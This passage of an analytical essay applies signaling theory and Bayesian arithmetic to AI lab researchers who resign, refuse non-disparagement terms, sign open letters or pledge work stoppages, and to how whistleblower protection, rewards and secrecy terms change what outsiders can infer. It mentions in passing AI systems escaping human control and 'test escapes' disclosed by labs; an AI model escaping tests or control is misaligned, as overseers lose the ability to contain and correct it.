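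Forlini's practical complaint still holds, since a regulator can act more easily on a named failure than on a general trend. But she was wrong to suggest that he had no remedy in mind, because he gave one to TIME, though not in his post.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's vested shares

Two years earlier, Kokotajlo himself had risked his OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. He had worked on AI governance there and left in April 2024, saying that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). OpenAI asked departing employees to sign the agreement, and its paperwork let it cancel the vested shares of anyone who refused. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85 percent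 of his family's net worth.

The percentage matters as much as the sum. Economists often assume that losing a given share of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth, which makes the pain proportional to the logarithm of wealth before the loss divided by wealth after it. On that assumption, losing $2 million would hurt Kokotajlo's family 18 times as much as it would hurt a family with $20 million. (The gap shrinks if future earnings count as wealth, since a young researcher can expect to earn a good deal more.)

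By refusing to sign, Kokotajlo risked $2 million in vested shares to keep his freedom to criticize OpenAI. The shares were not pay for future work, and boredom with the job can't explain his refusal, because he was leaving whether he signed or not. A former employee with nothing critical to say would have signed and kept the money. One with a grudge might have refused, but the amount at stake makes that less likely.

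Even so, the refusal supports only part of Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk. He told The New York Times in June 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 percent. If freedom to speak would be worth $10 million to him in the event that the danger is real, accepting a certain loss of $2 million shows that he put the chance at 20 percent or more, but outsiders have only his word that he put it as high as 70 percent.

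Kokotajlo may have lost none of the money in the end. After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not take it from people who declined to sign. The company then released most former employees from the agreements they had signed. If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo still had his shares, although it is unclear what he has done with them since.

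A refusal can be a costly signal even if the person ends up losing nothing, because the signal depends on what they expected to lose when they chose. Suppose Kokotajlo had thought there was a 50 percent chance that OpenAI would cancel his shares. His expected loss would have been $1 million, and his refusal would imply an estimate of at least 10 percent. If he had been sure that the company would back down under public pressure, his refusal would imply very little. Nothing suggests he was that confident. Employees who left after OpenAI changed course risked no vested shares by declining to sign, so outsiders could learn much less from their refusals.

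The loss could also have turned out far larger than he expected. Investors valued OpenAI at about $86 billion in early 2024. At the $1 trillion valuation the company now hopes for, a $2 million holding would have grown to about $23 million, ignoring dilution from shares issued since. Outsiders should not treat a refusal as stronger evidence because of growth that nobody foresaw.

Refusers should not lose credit because they later do well. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). They were leaving an established lab for a venture that might well have failed, although a $2 trillion valuation now makes it look as if they sacrificed nothing. But people who start companies usually hope to get rich, so even in 2021 their departure was a weaker sign of worry than leaving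 for a job with no such prospects.

Kokotajlo's refusal also led to OpenAI's exit paperwork becoming public. Whatever people thought of his forecasts, they could now see from the documents how the company had treated potential critics. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI development.

### Departures with less known about the price

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, reports that people more senior than Coxon had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. The table compares five other people who left AI companies with public criticism or warnings. How much money they gave up is unknown.

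| Who left, and when | Work | Main concern | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Neural network research at Google | AI may become smarter than people and escape control | Spoke publicly about the risks |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Joined Anthropic |
| Steven Adler, November 2024 (announced January 2025) | Safety research at OpenAI | The race to build general AI is a reckless gamble | Wrote independently about AI safety |
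| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team | The world faces many connected crises | Planned to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Research on building and pricing models at OpenAI | Advertising will give OpenAI reasons to manipulate users | Explained her decision in The New York Times |

Hinton probably gave up the least relative to what he had. He was 75, had sold a company to Google for $44 million a decade earlier, and told the BBC that it was time to retire. He said he left to discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. His sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of risk. His change of mind was more informative, since he had helped invent the technology and had long believed that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. Outsiders could have learned about it just as well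 if he had stayed at Google and been free to talk.

Leike complained about conduct he had seen himself. He wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. TIME reported that OpenAI had dedicated 20 percent of its computing resources to the problem his team worked on. In principle, company records could show whether the team received it. Altman later promised at least 20 percent for safety efforts across the whole company, which would be easier to meet because the category is broader.

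Leike's move to Anthropic was consistent with his complaint, which was about OpenAI. It would have undercut a claim that nobody should build such systems, but he had not made one. The move also reduced his net loss, because a rival that pays well can replace much of what a researcher gives up by leaving. It may have made him richer, though he could not have counted on that. Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion in early 2024, so if it reaches $2 trillion, its shares will have risen far more than OpenAI's. The terms of his hiring are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether he expected to lose any money.

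Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, the usual vesting period for a first grant of shares. He may have had little left to forfeit from that grant, though any later ones would still have been vesting. Axios drew the same contrast between Coxon and earlier researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Adler announced his departure about two months after leaving, saying that the pace of AI development terrified him and that no lab had a solution to alignment. His safety work gave him the expertise to make these judgments about the whole industry, but he named no particular test or decision that outsiders could look into.

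Sharma gave up a senior job to study poetry, which is hard to explain as a bid for a better salary. His letter was the hardest to connect with any particular danger. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons." Someone might write such a letter after seeing an alarming test result, or after a long period of doubt about how to live. The profile of Coxon connects Sharma's warning with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, but Sharma left in February, about two months before Anthropic announced it. Outsiders can be fairly sure that he was troubled, but they learn little about any system Anthropic was building.

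Hitzig's complaint was much narrower. She left OpenAI after two years, in the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She did not call advertising wrong in itself. She argued that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that a business selling advertising against those conversations would be tempted to exploit them. The timing ties her resignation to its stated cause, and anyone could confirm that the advertisements existed. Her inside knowledge mattered for a further claim, that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. What she gave up to make that claim is unknown, but it needs less support from a sacrifice than a forecast of extinction does, because users and regulators can watch how the company uses advertising.

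## What the number of refusers and of colleagues who stay reveals

When one researcher resigns over a danger, skeptics can point to colleagues with the same access who stayed, and argue that more of them would have left if they had seen the same threat. The example of the lab about to train a new system shows that this objection can be as strong as the evidence from the refusal.

An insider there refuses 8.2 percent of the time if the danger is real and 2.8 percent if it is not, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 2.9, while staying has a ratio of 91.8/97.2, or about 0.94. That is very weak evidence of safety, but many more people stay than leave. Suppose the lab has 20 equally informed researchers who judge independently, and one refuses:

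2.93 × 0.944¹⁹ ≈ 0.99

If an outsider starts with a 10 percent estimate that the system is dangerous, one refusal among 20 experts should leave that estimate unchanged, because the 19 who stay offset the evidence from the one who leaves. On average, 1.6 of the 20 would refuse if the system were dangerous and 0.6 if it were safe, and one refusal is about halfway between. Two refusals would raise the estimate to 25 percent and three to 51 percent, while no refusals should lower it to 3 percent.

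For a bigger lab, the same arithmetic gives a result that is hard to believe. One refusal among 100 researchers would have a ratio of 0.01, so outsiders should treat the news as overwhelming evidence of safety. The calculation relies on two doubtful assumptions, that a tenth of concerned people leave and that colleagues reach their views independently.

### Why worried people stay

Staying is evidence of safety only to the extent that a worried person would have left. In every row of the table, unconcerned people refuse a tenth as often as concerned people, so a single refusal has the same ratio, 2.9.

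| Concerned people who refuse | Ratio for 19 people staying | Ratio for one refusal and 19 staying | Outsider's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 2% | 0.81 | 2.4 | 21% |
| 0.2% | 0.98 | 2.9 | 24% |

If only one concerned person in 500 would ever refuse, the 19 who stay hardly matter.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal for a joint work stoppage, lists several reasons why worried researchers stay in their jobs. Some can't afford to lose their income or fear for their careers. Those on H-1B visas, a common US permit for skilled foreign workers, have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. Others doubt leaving would change anything, or think their own work is harmless. The proposal warns that the public may be wrongly taking researchers' continued work as a sign that the risks are small.

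In September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads oversight research at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers keep developing AI partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely. In the model of lost influence, the more worried such a researcher is, the more reason they have to stay.

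Others accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, and outsiders who disagree about that trade can learn nothing reassuring from their choice.

The objection is stronger when the colleagues who stay have none of these excuses. A researcher who has already sold a lot of shares, builds more capable models rather than safeguards, and could easily find other work might belong in the top row of the table, while a colleague on a visa with a family to support might belong in the bottom row. If 20 researchers like the first all saw the same alarming test result and stayed, outsiders would have some reason to think the result was less alarming than it sounded.

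### What colleagues said after Coxon resigned

When people who stay say what they believe, outsiders don't have to guess. Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, several colleagues at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who put the risk of extinction above 10 percent, said that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," according to Axios. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate," Lichtenberg reports.

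Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he is right, many of the people with the best access are worried but have stayed, so staying is weak evidence of what someone believes. But they may have been worried before they became senior, because Anthropic attracted people who already feared AI, and those who joined first have had the longest time to rise.

Even the chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly agreed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, quotes him as telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They differed on the remedy. Coxon had said that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be needed, while Amodei had written in an essay the day before that pacing AI did not mean halting training. Amodei's remark doesn't show that they agreed on the size of the danger, since someone who puts the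 chance of disaster at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both have made it. paddo therefore goes too far in concluding that the two never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in control.

These statements change the calculation because a worried colleague who stays but voices that worry is no longer evidence of safety. In the running example, outsiders who were certain the colleague was sincere could give the statement a ratio of 4, the maximum for any proof of one insider's concern. A refusal has a lower ratio, 2.9, because some refusers are not really concerned.

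Outsiders can't be certain, though, because researchers can easily say they are concerned when they aren't. Suppose that half of concerned researchers would speak up, that 10 percent of unconcerned ones would too, to get attention or please a worried boss, and that speaking up does not affect anyone's chance of refusing. A researcher who speaks and stays then has a ratio of 2.2, which raises the outsider's estimate from 10 to 20 percent. One who speaks and refuses has a ratio of 3.7, which raises it to 29 percent. Refusing makes the researcher's words more believable, but it adds less when they are already believable for other reasons.

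Hubinger's statement probably deserves more credit than one that carries no risk for the speaker. He told the public that his employer lacked a plan for its central problem while the company was preparing to sell shares. Many companies would punish that. Amodei's agreement a few days later suggests that Anthropic was unlikely to, and so that Hubinger risked less by saying it there.

Once insiders openly agree that the danger is serious, another resignation is mainly evidence about whether staying does any good, which outsiders can't learn from a shared estimate of the risk. The Next Web interprets Coxon and Hubinger as having faced the same argument about less careful rivals. Coxon decided that this argument no longer justified the work, while Hubinger decided that it did.

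### The July 2026 letter

Six weeks before Coxon left, he and Hubinger had both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on July 28 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By September the letter had roughly 1,400.

The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, but it did not ask any company to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised this wording because people could sign it whether or not they thought it was time for a slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, thought it was too soft. He complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's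 security problems, while signatories could mean the end of humanity.

Comments from 70 signatories show that people who disagreed about the risk signed the same letter. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans, with no known way to control them, "an insane and suicidal thing to do." Signaling theory calls this pooling. A signature shows that someone wants the option of slowing down, but an outsider can't tell from it whether the signer puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent or 50.

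Signing also carried little risk for many of them. Amodei signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so an employee who signed at either company was agreeing with management. Still, 267 signatories, or 24 percent, withheld their names, evidently because they saw some risk. Others took more risk than the letter required. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

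Many employees who did not sign may never have been invited to, so their absence may be weak evidence that they were unconcerned. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Those totals include people in sales, recruitment and other jobs far from the models, and the organizers seem to have concentrated on senior staff. Mowshowitz also noticed that almost nobody from SpaceX's AI business had signed, which might mean that staff there worry less, that nobody asked them, or that they had more to lose by signing.

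The letter does help estimate how often worried people leave. If Coxon was the only one of the 533 Anthropic signatories to refuse by mid-September, their refusal rate over those six weeks was about 0.2 percent, as in the bottom row of the table. The rate among seriously worried signatories must have been higher, because some of the 533 were not very worried. Even if it was ten times as high, about 2 percent as in the middle row, the fact that most colleagues stayed would still not cancel out the evidence from a refusal.

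### When refusers share sources and friends

Ten independent refusals in the running example would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 46,000, which would move an outsider from 10 percent to near certainty. Real refusals are seldom independent, because the refusers may have read the same internal report, talked to each other, or joined the company with the same fears.

In the extreme case, every researcher at a lab adopts the same assessment from a single report, and each then decides separately whether to refuse.

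| Number who refuse | Ratio if assessments are independent | Ratio if everyone shares one assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 46,000 | 4.0 |

When researchers share an assessment, a second refusal mostly rules out that the first researcher left for personal reasons. Outsiders then know that the group is concerned, and more refusals can't make that shared assessment any more accurate. In most real cases, researchers' assessments are partly shared and partly independent. If two researchers were equally likely to have shared an assessment or formed their own, two refusals would have a ratio of 5.1.

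Shared views also weaken the evidence from people who stay. If all 100 researchers at the larger lab relied on one report, a single refusal and 99 people staying would give a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.01. The 99 would show only that one assessment, which could be wrong, was probably reassuring.

Colleagues who know they have all seen the same evidence may also leave it to each other to act. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2024) shows that similar information can either encourage or discourage people from acting together when doing so requires personal sacrifice. Its simplest example, which has two people, can be adapted to refusals. Suppose that a researcher loses half as much by refusing as they gain if the danger is averted, and that two refusals are certain to avert it.

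When a single refusal would succeed 90 percent of the time, a researcher who has seen an alarming test has less reason to refuse if a colleague has probably seen it too and will refuse. If the chance of that is 40 percent, the researcher's refusal adds 58 percentage points to the probability of success, enough to justify refusing. If the chance is 90 percent, it adds only 18 points, which is not enough. The pattern reverses when a single refusal would succeed only 10 percent of the time. Refusing then adds 42 points if the colleague has a 40 percent chance of refusing, and 82 points if that chance is 90 percent.

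If one credible insider is enough to raise the alarm, a close-knit team may produce only one refusal even when its members are worried. If refusing has no effect unless many people do it, the same closeness makes joint refusals more likely, so the silence of the remaining colleagues is better evidence of safety.

Herding causes a different problem. Imagine a researcher who initially puts the risk at 50 percent, then lowers the estimate to 20 percent after running reassuring tests. Two colleagues then resign, which the researcher treats as independent evidence with a combined ratio of 8.6. The estimate rises to 68 percent. If this researcher would resign at anything above 50 percent, they will now resign despite their own tests. A colleague whose tests were alarming would also resign, so a third resignation gives outsiders no new information. Economists call this an *information cascade*,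 and Lichtenberg points out that an arbitrary event can start one.

The colleagues who backed Coxon had all read his post, so they may look as if they were following him. According to paddo, Mowshowitz called their support a preference cascade, in which people reveal beliefs they already held once it becomes easier to do so. In that case, even late statements are evidence of what each speaker thinks. Dated records can help show whether people were following Coxon or already held these beliefs. Hubinger had signed the July letter. Axios reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote two days before Coxon resigned that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes, so he could not have been following Coxon.

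### Why agreement across rival companies counts for more

Refusals from competing companies avoid some of these problems. Rivals run different tests on different models, and an OpenAI employee gains nothing from making Anthropic's products sound powerful. A quarrel with one manager can't explain departures from two firms. If one researcher from each of two companies refused and their assessments were independent, the ratio would be 8.6, compared with 3.9 for two refusers from one company who shared an assessment.

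Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, made a similar point about the July letter in Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. He said that because the industry has many bitter rivalries, a consensus this strong is a warning that deserves attention. People at more than one company also supported Coxon. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

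But researchers at rival labs are less independent of each other than the labs are. Coxon had worked at both companies, and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. People in AI safety read the same essays and go to the same parties. They may also share an interest in rules that favor established labs over newcomers. Agreement between rivals is most convincing when each side reports something it found in its own systems, so the test escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed are better evidence than two researchers' fears about the same published news.

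### Promising to act if enough others do

Some people who would never refuse alone might do so in a large group. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July letter because it helped create common knowledge, meaning that people know others are worried and know that the others know it too. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination then becomes possible. A conditional pledge is an attempt to move from common knowledge to coordinated refusal.

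Under the May 2026 proposal, each signatory would promise to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months if at least a given number of employees at every leading lab did the same. They could take leave, walk out or work only on safety. A website would verify where they worked and keep their names secret until the condition was met, but publish a running count for each lab without naming the lab. The proposal lists five American companies and two Chinese ones, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Its author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who would.

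Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, analyzes a related arrangement for people with controversial views. Supporters sign a statement privately, and an administrator publishes all their names together if, say, 200 people sign. Otherwise, nobody learns who signed. This removes the risk of being named in a group too small to protect its members. It works only if people trust the administrator and if the supporters who will sign whatever others do, whom Cashman calls the vanguard, are numerous enough to make success believable. The named signatories of the July letter might form a vanguard for another statement, but none of them promised in that letter to stop work.

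Pledging to refuse if enough others join has a lower expected cost than refusing outright, because signatories bear the full cost only if the pledge takes effect. Suppose refusing costs $1 million and is worth $10 million if the danger is real. The worried researcher from the earlier model, who sees a 20 percent chance of danger, expects to gain $1 million by refusing, while the unworried one, who sees a 2 percent chance, expects to lose $0.8 million. If a pledge has a 5 percent chance of taking effect, and brings the same costs and benefits when it does, the worried researcher expects to gain only $50,000 by signing and the unworried one expects to lose only $40,000.

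In principle the pledge still separates worried researchers from unworried ones, because the benefit has shrunk along with the cost. But much smaller side motives can now spoil it. The unworried researcher would resign only for admiration worth more than $0.8 million, but would sign for anything over $40,000. (Keeping the names secret helps, since nobody can admire an unknown signatory.) A small risk may also keep a worried researcher from signing. Cashman points out that people bear the cost of signing even if the effort fails. If the fear of a leak is as bad as losing $5,000, the worried researcher will sign only if the pledge has at least a 0.5 percent chance of taking effect. So if everyone expects the pledge to fail, it will fail, however worried they are.

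People may also sign on to a joint stoppage when they are less worried than they would need to be to refuse alone, because a stoppage might achieve more than a single resignation and would be harder for employers to punish. If it were worth $20 million if the danger were real, and cost each person $0.5 million, anyone who put the chance of disaster above 2.5 percent would gain by taking part, compared with 10 percent for refusing alone. Each signature would therefore be evidence of a milder worry, but the total would show how widespread that worry was.

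### What an untriggered pledge reveals

The proposal's condition is hard to meet because every lab has to reach the required number. Suppose each lab has an 80 percent chance of reaching it if the danger is real and a 50 percent chance if it is not. If the seven labs are independent, all of them would reach it 21 percent of the time in the first case and 0.8 percent in the second. A triggered pledge would have a likelihood ratio of 27 and should raise an outsider's estimate of the probability of danger from 10 to 75 percent. An untriggered pledge would have a ratio of 0.80 and should lower the estimate only to 8 percent, since the pledge would probably go untriggered either way.

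Outsiders would learn more from the running counts. If six labs reached the required number and one fell just short, the pledge would not take effect, but outsiders would have learned nearly as much as if it had. They would also need to know why the last lab fell short. Researchers at Chinese labs may face consequences beyond losing their jobs, so a low count there could reflect fear of the authorities. The plan to hide the labs' names would make this harder to judge.

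Cashman distinguishes between hiding who signed a failed statement and hiding that anyone attempted it. If the attempt stays hidden, outsiders cannot tell whether 190 people signed or nobody was ever asked to. But publishing a low count may discourage others from joining and alert employers to the organizing.

The proposal's author expects the number of signatures to help the case for regulation whether it is high or low. Many signatures would show that researchers are alarmed, and few would show that they are reluctant to act, so governments should not leave the industry to regulate itself. Both arguments for regulation may be right, but a high count and a low count can't both be evidence of danger. If a high count should make outsiders more worried about the technology, a low one should make them at least slightly less worried.

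Some signatories may back out even after a pledge is triggered, since it remains a promise until they stop work. Cashman warns of infiltrators who sign in bad faith and then repudiate the statement as soon as it appears. If a group needs 200 members who follow through to be safe, and as many as 10 percent might drop out, the organizers should wait for 223 signatures. For a work stoppage, outsiders could count the signatories still away from their usual work after a month, when each would have lost a month's pay or tested their employer's patience.

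## How legal protection, rewards and secrecy terms change the signal

If sacrifice makes a warning believable, a law that shields people who warn seems bound to make their warnings less believable. In the example of the lab about to train a new system, 10 percent of concerned insiders refuse, and so do 1 percent of the others. Suppose that legal protection raises those rates to 40 and 8 percent. The chance that an insider refuses is then:

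if the danger is real: 80% × 40% + 20% × 8% = 33.6%

if it is not: 20% × 40% + 80% × 8% = 14.4%

The likelihood ratio for a refusal falls from 2.9 to 2.3, so one refusal should raise an outsider's estimate of the danger from 10 percent to 21 percent instead of 25 percent. But outsiders can now infer more from silence, because a worried insider is more likely to have spoken. The table compares the two situations for a lab with 20 researchers who judge independently.

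| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio for one refusal | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Ratio for one person who does not refuse | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Average refusals if the system is dangerous | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| Average refusals if the system is safe | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Chance that nobody refuses despite real danger | 18% | Less than 0.1% |

With protection, a dangerous system typically produces about seven refusals, which should raise the outsider's estimate to 61 percent. A safe one produces about three, which should lower it to 2 percent. Without protection the typical numbers are two and one, and the estimates are 25 and 10 percent. Outsiders can therefore tell the two cases apart much better, even though each refusal counts for less. (They gain less if the researchers all share one assessment.)

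If protection led about 19 percent or more of unconcerned insiders to refuse, outsiders would learn less from each insider's choice than they would with no protection.

In the dollar model, any cost between $0.2 million and $2 million separates the worried researcher from the unworried one. A law that cut the cost from $1.9 million to $0.3 million would therefore leave outsiders just as well informed, and one that cut it from $3 million to $1 million would let them hear from the worried researcher for the first time. Only a cut to below $0.2 million would lead the unworried researcher to send the same signal. Lawmakers can also lower the cost selectively by protecting only people who have reasonable grounds for what they report, so that an employee who invents a danger still risks dismissal.

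### How threats silence complaints

A person may stay silent because they are unconcerned, because they are unwilling to make the sacrifice, or because someone threatened them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, later published as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), studied what an authority can learn from unverifiable complaints when the accused can retaliate. The principal in their model could be a regulator, the agent a manager at an AI lab, and the monitor a researcher.

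The manager gains 5 by secretly cutting short a safety test, but loses 10 if the regulator then inspects. The researcher knows what happened and can complain in confidence. The manager sees any inspection but not the complaint, and can threaten in advance to punish the researcher if the regulator inspects.

A regulator who readily acts on complaints but never inspects without one discourages researchers from complaining, because any inspection proves to the manager that somebody complained. The manager can threaten the researcher with something ruinous. If the researcher then keeps quiet, no inspection follows and the manager never has to carry out the threat.

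Occasional inspections without a complaint solve this. The researcher can then deny having complained, and the manager will sometimes have to carry out a punishment, at a loss, against someone who stayed silent. With the payoffs in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's example, the regulator does best to inspect after 50 percent of complaints and about 5 percent of the time when there is none. A manager who cuts the test short and lets the complaint through faces a 50 percent chance of losing 10, which cancels the gain of 5. Silencing the researcher requires threatening a punishment that would reduce the manager's own payoff by about 87. The manager would then face a 5 percent chance of losing both the 10 and the 87, an expected loss of about 5. Since neither option leaves a gain, the manager leaves the test alone.

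Anonymous hotlines often give whistleblowers less deniability than random inspections do. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) examined cases published by a British whistleblowing charity and found that in most of them only a few people, and sometimes only one, had known the facts. If three people saw an alarming test result, leaving the name off a complaint hardly protects the person who made it. A regulator known to inspect at random does protect them, because the inspection could have happened without a complaint.

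Chassang and Padró i Miquel also proved that under any single inspection policy of this kind, no one can infer the amount of misconduct from the number of complaints alone. Few complaints may mean good behavior or effective threats, and many may come from people with grudges. They attribute eBay's feedback, which was 99.1 percent positive, to fear of retaliation.

The regulator can learn more by changing the policy. Suppose it doubles the inspection rate both for labs with complaints and for labs without. An inspection then reveals no more than before about who complained, so threats work as well as they did, and a researcher will change what they report only if their manager's conduct has changed. More inspections can only improve that conduct. If complaints fall from 30 to 20 percent of labs, managers must have been misbehaving at at least 10 percent of labs before the change. The practical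 advice is to make complaining safe first and step up enforcement afterward.

### When the regulator waits for a second complaint

A regulator might guard against grudges by acting only when several people complain. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) shows how this can fail when the punishment is severe and unsuccessful accusers suffer retaliation.

In one hypothetical case, a manager oversees two safety tests, each run by a different researcher, and the regulator will shut the project down only if both researchers complain. The manager has so much to lose from a shutdown that they will falsify at most one test. The researcher who sees this can work out that the other probably saw nothing and will stay quiet, so a complaint would fail and bring retaliation. The researcher whose test was honest now has more reason to suspect that the manager falsified the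 other one, which makes it a good time for a false accusation if that researcher holds a grudge. As a result, who complains depends less and less on what happened.

Pei and Strulovici find that as the punishment grows, complaints become almost worthless as evidence, even taken together, and misconduct becomes common. If the regulator acts only when it is 75 percent sure of misconduct, and complaints barely change its opinion, they can trigger action only if it was already nearly 75 percent sure. The rate of misconduct therefore settles close to 75 percent. With a single witness, a harsher punishment instead makes the report more informative and misconduct rarer.

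One proposed remedy is to make the punishment milder, so that a single complaint may be enough to bring it about. For an AI lab, this suggests letting one complaint trigger an inspection, and ordering a shutdown only if the inspectors' findings justify it.

Colleagues may also withhold support because giving evidence would expose their own conduct to scrutiny, and protecting the original complainant does not remove that risk. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models this problem in British hospitals. In the model, employment protection can increase the number of reports without increasing the number upheld. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who testify, based on the leniency that competition authorities offer to cartel members. A team that had skipped safety tests together would face the same problem. Thirty years of hospital inquiries fit this account,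 but also fit simpler ones, such as weak enforcement.

Much of this does not carry over to a public resignation. Someone who resigns publicly gives up deniability and loses the job whether or not anyone acts on the warning. The public can't commit in advance to a rate of inspection, as the regulator does. Researchers can see each other's resignations, while Pei and Strulovici's accusers act without knowing what the others have done. Their argument also depends on each witness seeing a separate act. If two researchers study the same dangerous AI system, one who is alarmed should expect the other to be alarmed too. In both models, the witness knows for certain what the accused did, whereas a researcher who fears a future system is making a judgment. The models are most useful for interpreting complaints that outsiders never hear about, and they give good reason not to assume that a lab is safe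 because outsiders hear no complaints.

### Paying people to report

A reward goes further than protection because it can make reporting profitable. If reporting costs a researcher $1 million and brings a guaranteed $3 million, even someone who sees no danger will report, so the report is no evidence of what they believe.

Any credibility then has to come from checking. Suppose the authority pays only if its investigators confirm the report, and they confirm 60 percent of true reports and 5 percent of false ones. With a $3 million reward, a truthful researcher can expect $1.8 million on average, which is more than the $1 million cost. A researcher who makes up a report can expect only $150,000, which is less than the cost. Any reward between about $1.7 million and $20 million would attract true reports and deter false ones, even among people who care only about money.

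Combining rewards with legal protection can encourage false reports. If the law cut the cost of reporting to $0.1 million, any reward above $2 million would make it worthwhile to invent a report. An authority that protects reporters well should therefore pay smaller rewards or check reports more carefully.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, already pays large sums for high-quality information that it can act on. The same approach suits a claim that managers falsified a test, but not a forecast that AI will escape human control within ten years, because nobody could confirm the forecast in time to pay. Rewards would therefore encourage people to disclose evidence of particular failures, but not their broadest fears.

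Pei and Strulovici consider compensating lone accusers for the retaliation they face. This can restore much of the value of their reports. But the authority has to fund the payments, and the accused and the accuser could arrange an accusation and split the money.

### What secrecy terms take away

Employers can use secrecy terms to deter experts from speaking. Non-disparagement terms suppress the warning itself. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign terms that would have kept him from criticizing the company. Confidentiality terms forbid experts from disclosing the inside information that would support a warning. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection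 Right On Its First Try*).

If non-disparagement terms silenced nine out of ten people who would otherwise refuse publicly, regardless of their reasons, the ratio for each remaining refusal would still be 2.9. But the ratio for silence would rise from 0.94 to 0.99, so outsiders could learn almost nothing from the absence of warnings, whereas legal protection makes that absence more informative.

Confidentiality terms change what outsiders should infer when a refuser produces no documents. The common complaint about Jacob Coxon was that he produced none. Suppose 60 percent of people who refuse over a real danger have documents that show it, and 5 percent of those who refuse over a safe system have documents that seem to show a danger.

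| What outsiders see | If refusers are free to publish | If secrecy terms stop nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with documents | 80% | 80% |
| Refusal without documents | 12% | 24% |

The percentages are the outsider's estimates of the danger, starting from 10 percent. When people are free to publish, a refuser who shows no evidence probably has none, so the refusal counts for very little. Missing documents are only weak evidence against the warning if secrecy terms bind most refusers, and outsiders then have to rely mainly on what the refuser gave up. How much Coxon's lack of documents counts against him therefore depends partly on what secrecy terms, if any, he had signed.

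Hard evidence can also replace sacrifice. If the same figures held for an employee who gave up nothing, their documents alone would raise the estimate from 10 to 57 percent, while perfect proof of one insider's sincerity could justify an estimate of only 31 percent. A company that makes its staff keep every document secret, then dismisses their warnings as unsupported, is relying on a lack of evidence that it caused.

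Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A test report might explain how to break into a power grid, and a rival could copy a training method. Those are reasons to let employees take such material to someone who can keep it confidential.

### What the law protects

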